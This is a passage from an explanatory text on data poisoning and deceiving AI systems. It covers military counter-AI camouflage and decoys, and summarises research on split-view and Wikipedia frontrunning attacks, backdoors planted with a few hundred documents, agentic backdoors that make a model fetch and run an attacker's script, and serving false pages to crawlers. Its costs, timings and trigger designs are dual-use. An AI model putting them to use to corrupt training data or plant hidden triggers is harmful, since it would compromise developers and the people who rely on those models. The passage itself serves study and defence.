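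An enemy could design a reserve mode to resemble something harmless, so that it falls inside a known cluster. Even when a signal is recognised as unfamiliar, the pilot still doesn't know what the radar belongs to or how to jam it. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study for the research organisation RAND, concluded that US Air Force systems need to update within seconds to minutes to keep up with the most advanced threats. The existing process is much too slow for that.

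In the terms of the malware formula, a military adversary controls e and can change it overnight. A detector may identify 95% of an enemy's radars in peacetime, and no peacetime test would show anything wrong. But on the first day of a war, the enemy may switch much of its equipment to settings that nobody has recorded. It can surprise the other side with each setting only once, because the other side starts recording as soon as the setting is on the air. Keeping a setting off the air in peacetime also means that the enemy's own forces can't freely practise with it.

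Because of secrecy, there is little public evidence about how well reserve modes work against AI. *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022), a sponsored article from the test equipment manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz, is one of the few sources to state plainly that systems with fixed threat libraries are vulnerable to them. The company was promoting equipment for training and testing such systems, so the claim deserves some caution, but it follows directly from how the libraries work. There is no public information on how many reserve modes any country has or how badly they would confuse a learned classifier.

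### Ukraine's drone footage

An army can avoid transmitting with a particular radar setting for years, but it has to drive its trucks during a war. Ukrainian cameras have filmed Russian vehicles in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has turned the footage into training data on a scale that no other country has publicly matched.

According to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*, Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said early in 2026 that allies would be able to train their software on Ukraine's combat data, including millions of hours of drone video. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the resulting scheme offers millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Partners can train models on them without direct access to sensitive information.

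The ministry has also opened a training platform called Avengers Labs to Ukrainian arms companies and, after vetting, to firms from partner countries. Companies must show that they have no Russian ties or business. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones among the targets in the platform's dataset, most of which comes from Ukraine's battle management system, DELTA. The ministry says a system trained on this data detects about 70% of enemy targets, by day and night, across more than 100,000 video streams a month.

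The 70% may have the same weakness as the 95% in the malware example, because calculating it requires knowing how many targets there were. If the ministry counted only targets that people found in the same footage, the total leaves out vehicles that both the people and the software missed, and the real share is lower.

The vetting keeps the images away from Russia, but the announcements are public. A Russian commander can learn from them who collects the data, which kinds of vehicle it covers and that new footage arrives constantly. With thousands of drones overhead every day, he could guess most of this without the announcements. But he can't easily learn how developers select and label the frames, or how often they retrain.

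### The striped trucks

By July 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white zebra stripes or swirling geometric patterns. *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, a Euromaidan Press article drawing on reporting by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, cites two outside experts on why this might work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that a model learns to associate shapes, textures, colours and markings with each kind of target. Russian vehicles usually share the same camouflage, so the model learns to use it to identify them. A truck in an unfamiliar pattern may have too few of the expected features for the model to recognise it.

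Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin called the striped trucks "out of distribution", meaning that the paint stops them from resembling the images in the training set. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness brittleness, because vision models often rely on a few very specific features and fail when those features change.

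The experts inferred the motive from the photographs. They reasoned that such conspicuous paint would be a strange way to hide a truck from people, so it probably targets software. No one has published measurements of whether the stripes reduce detection, or by how much.

There are also reasons to expect the paint to have a limited effect. A pattern in ordinary paint doesn't hide a warm engine from a thermal camera, which records heat. Ukrainian developers treat thermal tracking at night as a separate task from optical tracking by day, so a pattern that defeats one model may not affect the other. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology agency, also said that a human always authorises a strike, and an operator who looks at the screen can easily see a zebra-striped truck. The paint would matter more where software searches a wide area and shows the operator only what it has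 found.

Once a Ukrainian drone films a striped truck and someone labels the frame, a model retrained on it can recognise the pattern. The stripes may even help the model identify military trucks, since hardly any civilian trucks have them. Russian units then need another pattern, and the swirls suggest they are already trying some. The Brave1 spokesperson said that Russian forces constantly test new camouflage and Ukrainian developers adapt to it.

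The formula from the malware example gives a rough idea of what speed is worth in this cycle. Suppose that Ukrainian developers need two weeks to retrain after a new pattern appears, and that all Russian trucks change pattern every eight weeks. The trucks then wear an unfamiliar pattern for a quarter of the time, so e = 0.25. If the model finds 70% of familiar trucks and 30% of unfamiliar ones, it finds 60% on average. Retraining in one week would raise this to 65%, and so would persuading the Russians to repaint half as often. (The numbers are invented, and in practice units repaint at different times.)

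Paint is cheaper than retraining a model. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that cleaning and labelling data is, along with training, the most expensive and slowest part of building one. But the model can keep every old pattern it has learned, so each new painted pattern has to differ from all of them.

### Decoys

Besides using stripes to make real targets look unfamiliar, an adversary can use decoys to make false targets look real. Russian forces have painted outlines of aircraft on the ground at military sites to draw strikes. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. US defence officials later cited this as a simple way to interfere with image recognition.

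A decoy can draw fire during an attack because its features lead the model to mistake it for a real target. It can also affect later models, since an analyst has to label the footage. If he labels a painted outline as an aircraft, the decoy poisons the training data and the next model learns that outlines are aircraft, even if the painters never thought about training. If he labels it correctly, the collector gains a useful example, and the next painted aircraft will probably fool fewer models. An army that wants to avoid helping the collector this way has a reason to save its best decoys, just as it saves its reserve modes.

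Chinese military writers have thought systematically about deceiving AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert in which the Blue side appeared to wipe out the Red side's artillery. Red's commander had filled the range with decoy guns and imitations of the signals from units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the decoys as targets, and when Blue fired at them, it revealed the positions of its own guns. Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

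The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls this field counter-AI warfare, and an article in its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, divides it into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. The attacks on data include feeding an opponent junk or corrupted examples, and using coatings and emitters to make a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, and even its engine vibration, match those of a different vehicle. Chinese companies already advertise camouflage that works against radar and infrared sensors as well as cameras. Unlike the paint on the Russian trucks, such coatings can also fool infrared sensors, so collectors can't assume that a thermal camera will see through every disguise.

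These sources show what Chinese officers want to be able to do and what companies want to sell them, but they are weaker evidence of what works. The account of the exercise comes from the commander who won it, and an exercise opponent may be easier to fool than a real one. PLA writers also take seriously the threat of deception against their own side. One air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its training so that pilots had to tell them apart, and other articles recommend war games in which commanders practise overruling a mistaken machine. Such drills could also supply the labelled pictures of decoys that a targeting model would need.

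### The argument for poisoning enemy datasets

Painted trucks and decoys enter an opponent's training data only if the opponent films them. A state could also try to corrupt the dataset directly. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should poison the training data of Chinese or Russian military AI before any war. This could, for example, make enemy drones more likely to misidentify American vehicles. Conti thinks an agent with access to a laboratory, contractor or data store would have the best chance of success, though this is also the hardest and riskiest route.

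The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. These operations need a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind them in peacetime, but would apply three of its principles anyway. Distinction would limit the poisoning to military systems. Proportionality would require that expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage.

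Proportionality is the hardest of the three to satisfy. To weigh the expected harm, planners must predict how someone else's model will behave after training on the planners' examples, usually without being able to see the rest of the data or test the result. A model that has learned to overlook American vehicles might also confuse other vehicles, including civilian ones. Conti recognises part of the problem and proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Conti also says that planners should describe misidentification as statistically more likely, rather than promise it. A narrow trigger would reduce the danger to civilians if it worked as designed, but nobody could confirm that before the war.

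Conti also raises several practical objections. China and Russia are developing defences, including checks on where data comes from and searches for unusual examples. They could retaliate in kind, and the United States is vulnerable because its military and related systems use open, commercial and foreign datasets. An enemy might keep using a damaged system because it still destroys things. If that system then killed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States, and would have some grounds for doing so if it found the manipulated data. Conti thinks protecting American troops justifies the risk, given careful targeting and oversight.

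Conti expects much of the benefit of poisoning to come from lost confidence, as commanders who distrust their software hesitate or go back to slower human judgement. But they will lose confidence only if they suspect poisoning, and once they suspect it they can search the data, retrain from a clean copy and accuse the United States. If the poisoning stays secret, its value depends entirely on the model making the intended mistake at the right moment, after years in which the enemy may have replaced the model several times.

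*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats the same delay as an advantage for the attacker. A manipulation can lie dormant until a crisis or a particular signal sets it off, and meanwhile defenders can't be sure their data is clean. Hershkovitz considers current detection weak compared with the threat and advises governments to assume that some poisoning will succeed. The four cases that illustrate the study's summary concern a chatbot, public web data, a network of propaganda sites and a model for dosing a blood-thinning drug, but none involved a military dataset.

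## Planting material in web datasets

To corrupt a military dataset, a state first has to find it and then get someone near it. Many civilian datasets require neither step, because their makers publish where the data comes from. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of earlier papers had simply assumed an attacker could change the training data. They described two cheap ways for an outsider to do so. One requires knowing what a collector will copy, and the other requires knowing when the collector will copy it.

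### Split-view poisoning

The makers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, which would fill hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. Developers who want to train on the dataset run a program that downloads the images, and they may do this years after the makers of the list saw them.

In split-view poisoning, the people who compile a list of picture addresses and the developers who later download from it see different pictures at the same address. The attacker needs control of the address, and the easiest way to get it is to buy a lapsed domain name. Owners lease their domain names, and when one stops paying, anyone can take over the lease and put new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker doesn't need to know when a developer will download the collection, because every download after the purchase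 fetches the new pictures. The original filtering doesn't catch them because it happened before the list was published.

The attacker can't change the captions but can read them all, and so can pick domains whose captions contain a useful word.

Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such collections and ranked the lapsed ones by how many images a dollar would buy. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Old lists are the most exposed. Lapsed domains held 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, and 0.3% of those in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. But new lists can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent gathering the addresses.

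Buying a domain helps an attacker only if people are still downloading the pictures. To check whether they were, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each collection and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a visitor as downloading a collection only if it requested at least 90% of the collection's addresses on those six domains, including some on each, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. Even under this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months. Most visitors also requested the images in the order of the collection's list. That order is random, so these visitors were almost certainly working through the list. The researchers sent back only error messages, but an attacker could have sent pictures.

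They then tested the effect of such pictures on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten chosen pictures, they found 1,000 entries whose captions contained a wrong label, such as "apple", and replaced the image in each entry with the chosen picture. They did the same with ten harmless pictures, using captions of images that were marked as unsafe in the list. All the entries came from domains that were for sale, and the domains for each set of ten pictures cost no more than $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered copy gave the wrong label to 60% of the first ten pictures. A filter for unsafe images that relies on such a model wrongly flagged 90% of the second ten.

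The 1,000 entries for each picture made up about 0.00025% of the collection. The success rates are rough because the researchers trained only one model, with all twenty attacks in it. But an attack that needed 1% of the data would have been out of reach for most people, and these needed thousands of times less.

The situation has partly improved since then. Six of the collections now come with a digital fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, which lets a downloader reject any picture that has changed. Three large collections released after the paper first appeared have no hashes. Split-view poisoning doesn't work on archives such as Common Crawl, which store the pages themselves, so attackers need a different approach for most text datasets.

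### Frontrunning

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a training set. However, developers use snapshots of the site rather than the live pages, and a false sentence that is on a page when it is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. In a frontrunning attack, an adversary makes the edit just before the page is copied.

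At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs shared the work, each going through its own articles in numerical order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikipedia publishes the start time of each run, and the programs' speed hardly changes from one run to the next. If t₀ is the start of the current run, and the previous run started at s₀ and reached an article at time s, the attacker can predict that the current run will reach it at about

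t = t₀ + (s − s₀).

Wikipedia doesn't publish the time at which each article is copied into a snapshot, but it does publish the time of every edit. The copying must have happened between the last edit that is in the old snapshot and the first one that isn't. These two edits may be days apart for a single article, but the programs copy articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles usually narrow the gap to less than an hour.

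This timeline uses invented times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June, 00:00 | A snapshot run starts |
| 1 June, 09:00 | The run copies the article, nine hours after the start |
| 20 June, 00:00 | The next run starts, and the attacker predicts a copy at 09:00 |
| 20 June, 08:30 | The attacker adds a false sentence |
| 20 June, 08:55 | The run, slightly faster this time, copies the article with the sentence |
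| 20 June, 09:10 | A volunteer removes the sentence from the live page |

The attack can fail if the edit is made too late or too early. If the run had reached the article at 08:20, the edit would not have been made yet. If the volunteer had removed the sentence at 08:45, it would have been gone before the run reached the article.

Carlini and colleagues estimated both risks from 18 months of edit records. Most of their predictions of when an article would be copied were within 30 minutes of the time they later worked out, which was itself uncertain by about 30 minutes. Roughly 32% of the edits that volunteers undid had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

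The 6.5% is easier to interpret as the chance that one well-timed edit gets in. To poison that share of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit every article, and the researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia would block the attacker long before then. For a single edit, though, the estimate is probably too low, because they assumed the worst for the attacker whenever the copying time was uncertain and didn't count second attempts on the same article. They calculated the estimate without making any test edits, for ethical reasons.

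Of 35 non-English Wikipedia editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a median estimate of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict more precisely when an article will be copied. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because they have less other text to train on. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested copying the articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while volunteers check it.

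### Signs of real use

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a collection, by searching for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures since the list came out. In CC-3M, a collection of 3.3 million images, one domain met both conditions. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 183 million pictures had changed at least slightly. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious.

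A careful attacker could have escaped this search, which covered only part of LAION-400M and none of Wikipedia. Still, the search found no sign that anyone had used the method, although it had been available for years.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 documents produced by tools for feeding false pages to AI crawlers in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and one such page in FineWeb. These tools give false pages to any crawler that visits, so their users didn't need to know about a particular dataset. One page among FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens is very unlikely to affect a model.

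### How many documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the poison's share of the training data. Researchers used to state the amount of poison as such a share, for example 0.1%. If the share determined success, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poison to reach the same share.

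The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they ran each setup three times.

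Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

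where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token in turn. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was by then noticeably damaged.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model, so the attack worked on the larger model even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training, after the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. A likely reason is that larger models learn more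 from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

The team repeated the test with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. They further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training step, possibly because it has to learn over several updates and each step provides only one.

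### Fine-tuning and decay

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. This took about the same number of poisoned examples when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. When they trained the German backdoor into OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size.

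For GPT-3.5-turbo, they fitted the success rate with the formula

success = (2/n)^(0.9^b),

where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger, with 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. A program searched for a simple expression that fitted the results, and others might fit as well, so the formula is not a reliable guide to much larger datasets.

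Backdoors can fade with further training on clean text. When the researchers trained the German-switching models this way, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three cases they couldn't say why. In Llama, enough clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost completely.

Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the defenders knew that the backdoor involved answering in German, whereas a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

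The result that 250 documents are enough has several limits. It applies to a crude behaviour that is easy to learn, and Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, describes it as a finding about simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, evenly spread, so none were lost before training. They didn't put the pretrained models through the full process that turns a raw model into a product. The largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, while Dolma 3 has about 23 times as many. Nothing in the results suggests that larger datasets would require more documents, but no one has tested this.

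### Replications and challenges from 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the main claim but found that more poisoned examples were needed. It fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times to plant a hidden misuse of software tools, and counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. Success was predicted by the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This is good evidence that 250 is not a universal threshold. It is a weaker test than the Llama experiment of whether the required number stays constant as clean data increases, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment.

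In a harder test, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives everything developers do afterwards. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

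The most effective poison consisted of ordinary technical documents, such as notes on software changes, which stated as fact that the trigger called for the command but never showed the behaviour. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any folder path containing a particular company's name, which could come up in normal work at that company.

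With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts with the folder name, and on 10.5% of those with the rare string. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Documents that stated the rule worked much better than sample conversations that showed the agent obeying it, which reached only 3.2% with the folder name. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but contains nothing to correct a false belief.

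The later training even made the backdoor work more often. The rare string worked on 0.4% of prompts right after pretraining and on 13.1% after the first round of fine-tuning, which taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning could easily have missed the backdoor.

The attack also worked better in larger models. With the folder name, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the result fits the idea that larger models learn more from each document. The comparison doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters, because the two never varied separately.

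The main difference from the 250-document result is the amount of poison. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That rate may still be useful to an attacker with thousands of chances. But a behaviour that must survive later training and carry over to new situations seems to need far more poisoned documents than getting a model to output gibberish does.

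For general sabotage, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models become on clean text when a fraction ε of their training tokens is corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The same number of bad documents therefore does less damage in a larger dataset. A backdoor can escape this dilution because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little reason to unlearn the response.

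Surprisingly, the exponent a was not a whole number. At the best setting for clean data, the error curve is flat, like the bottom of a bowl. A little poison moves the model away from that setting by a distance proportional to ε, and the error grows with the square of that distance. Under smooth conditions a should therefore be 2, and a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues trace the discrepancy to rare but informative examples. A learner can reduce the poison's effect by limiting the influence of extreme examples, but it then learns less from them. In their simplified model, the best compromise produces fractional exponents. They hypothesize that this explanation also applies to real language models.

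### Survival on the way to the training set

All these experiments started with poison that was already in the data. Someone who plants pages on the web loses most of them before training begins. If N is the number of planted pages and s the share that survives crawling, deduplication and filtering, the expected number in the training set is n = sN. To get n documents in, the adversary must plant

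N = n/s.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of planted pages survive. Planting 250/0.05 = 5,000 pages would then yield 250 survivors on average, but the adversary would have only about an even chance of reaching 250, since the number of survivors varies by luck. If each page survives or fails independently, planting about 5,650 would raise that chance to about 98%. But pages often won't survive or fail independently. If all 5,000 are on one domain and that domain is on a blocklist, none survives.

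Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much text planted in comments on other people's websites is lost in processing. They replaced existing comments with their own in a private copy of Common Crawl pages, then ran those pages through the public tools used to build Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
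| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives the extraction of text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for length, repetition and similar faults | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the last four figures gives a survival rate of about 4% for a comment that is already on a crawled page, close to the invented 5%. Multiplying all five gives 0.13%, the chance of success on a page picked at random from the crawl. For 250 comments to survive, an adversary who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts, and one who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,250 successful posts. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, because each comment was on a different page. Advertisements did not work at all, because they load only when a browser runs the page's code, which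 Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

Some of these figures may overstate what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, so the 4% doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never visits a page. They also assumed that any page with comments would accept a new one, although many sites have moderators or spam filters.

The 250 threshold may not apply to comments either. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 surviving comments would contain only a few percent as much poison as 250 of those documents. No one has shown that this is enough. Gibberish is also less likely to survive if a developer has a language model rewrite web text before training, as some do. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two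 thirds of the planted claims written as normal prose.

Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison. Clean fine-tuning reduced this difference from 11.2 points to 2.3. Larger models generally kept less of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes ordinary answers, which a general preference affects but a backdoor doesn't until its trigger appears.

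The 4% survival rate makes it possible to compare how much an adversary would have to post for each planted backdoor. The table does not adjust for the difference in length between comments and documents.

| Planted behaviour | Documents in the training data | Result | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | Worked at every model size | 6,250 |
| Running a script after a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts | 62,500 |
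| Running a script after a rare string | about 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts | 12.5 million |
| Running a script after a folder name | about 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts | 12.5 million |

A spammer with automated tools could post a few thousand comments, but posting twelve million would take a large campaign, which site owners and search engines would have many chances to notice.

An adversary who knows the pipeline can reduce these numbers by raising s. The filters behind Dolma 3 are public, so anyone can test a page against them before publishing it and look for host pages that already pass. Zhang and colleagues report that a small formatting change raised the share of one tool's output that survived a public filtering process from 16.4% to 91.9%. For 250 pages to survive, an adversary would have to get about 1,500 crawled at the first rate and about 270 at the second.

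## Giving AI crawlers false pages

A site's owner controls the server that answers every request, so she can send one page to crawlers and another to human readers if the server can tell them apart. This is easier than planting comments on other people's websites, which requires getting past moderators and then hoping that a crawler visits.

### Recognising a crawler

A website can most easily recognize a crawler, such as Common Crawl's CCBot, by its name and network address. The name can also indicate the crawler's purpose. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data and programs with other names to fetch pages for ChatGPT's search. If a crawler disguises both its name and its address, the website may still recognize it by behavior unusual for a person, such as opening thousands of pages an hour or following links that aren't visible on the screen.

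In *Feeding the Crawlers* (2026), Silvers describes building a website for an invented company to attract crawlers. A program wrote pages on request for tens of billions of possible addresses, and the site didn't block or slow any visitor. In five months the site served a billion requests. GPTBot made 151 million of them and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million, both under their own names. The busiest crawler made 248 million, always identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and giving Google as the page it came from. Silvers attributes this traffic, which surged every hour exactly on the hour, to Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. A site owner who relied on declared names would have mistaken about a quarter of the requests for human visits.

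GPTBot fetched the site's robots.txt file 5 times, while ClaudeBot fetched it about 245,000 times. GPTBot may still follow such files, since a crawler can use a stored copy. But if an owner adds a ban, it may be a while before GPTBot fetches the new version.

### Refusal, tarpits and AI Labyrinth

The simplest response to a crawler is to block it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains in July 2025, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reports that from 15 September 2026 the company would also block them on any page with ads, unless the owner opted in.

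A tarpit instead lets the crawler in and wastes its time. The best-known one, Nepenthes, came out in January 2025. Its creator, who goes by Aaron B, told 404 Media that it generates random links that lead only to more of its own pages. It sends these pages slowly and fills them with text from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. Short phrases look normal, but the text as a whole makes no sense. According to PC Gamer, site owners can use Nepenthes defensively, to bury their real pages among false ones, or offensively, to fill the crawlers' disks with nonsense.

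Zhang and colleagues measured how well a similar tool, Iocaine, traps a crawler. Their test crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request uncovered 4.37 new addresses on average, so the queue kept growing. When the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still waiting. A simple crawler would therefore leave only when it reached a limit set by its operator.

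A large crawler loses little by fetching false pages. Cloudflare said in 2025 that AI crawlers sent its network more than 50 billion requests a day, so the billion that Silvers' site received in five months equals about half an hour of that traffic. But Silvers' site had to answer up to 1,500 requests a second, and the Alibaba traffic overwhelmed the server. Nepenthes avoids some of this load by responding slowly, but its creator still warns that it uses the owner's processor heavily.

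Cloudflare runs a maze for site owners so they don't have to run their own. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. AI Labyrinth therefore adds hidden links to a customer's pages and shows them only to suspected scrapers. The links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance. Cloudflare tags the links with an instruction not to follow them, so crawlers that obey such instructions never enter the maze.

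Any visitor that goes four links deep into Cloudflare's maze is very likely a bot. Cloudflare records the visitor's characteristics and uses them to train its bot detectors, so the maze also serves as a honeypot. Crawler operators can avoid whatever looks like bait, as the attackers in the decoy experiments did, and some bots already check for hidden links. Cloudflare's announcement gives no figures for how much crawling the maze absorbs.

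### Cloaking

Cloaking means sending AI systems a different version of a page from the one people see at the same URL. The crawler doesn't have to follow a hidden link, and the false version replaces the real one in the collector's record. The method depends heavily on the site identifying crawlers correctly. A crawler disguised as Chrome gets the real page, and if the site mistakes a search engine's crawler for a training crawler, the false page may end up in search results. A collector can detect cloaking by fetching a page from several IP addresses and comparing the copies.

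Because OpenAI's crawlers have separate names, a site owner could send false pages to GPTBot and real ones to the others, and so keep any readers that ChatGPT's search brings. On Silvers' site, GPTBot made 151 million requests, while OpenAI's search crawler made about 170,000 and a third program, called ChatGPT, made 9,000. Blocking is easier to count than cloaking. Zhang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's figure of more than a million customers who had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, but there is no comparable count of sites that cloak.

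A site can also hide its content from crawlers by accident. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, audited propaganda in Common Crawl. It looked at Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Many of the network's pages load their text with code that only runs in a browser, so Common Crawl saved those pages without their text. The firms' paid press releases didn't need such code, and Common Crawl stored them properly.

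### Altered images

Artists who post pictures on someone else's platform don't control the server, but they can alter the pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that alters pictures to corrupt text-to-image models trained on them. Such a model may train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but only a small fraction show any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, about 0.1% have the word "dog" in their captions and 0.04% have "fantasy". To spoil what a model draws for "dog", an artist has to outweigh only the dog pictures, not the whole collection.

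The crude method is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. In the researchers' tests this worked with 500 to 1,000 pictures, but a filter can easily catch the mismatch. Nightshade hides it by starting with a correctly captioned picture of a dog, x, and a picture of a cat, x_A. It then searches for a change δ, too small for people to notice, that minimises

D(F(x + δ), F(x_A)).

Here F is the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features, and D is the distance between two such lists. A person still sees a dog, but a model in training receives features close to those of a cat.

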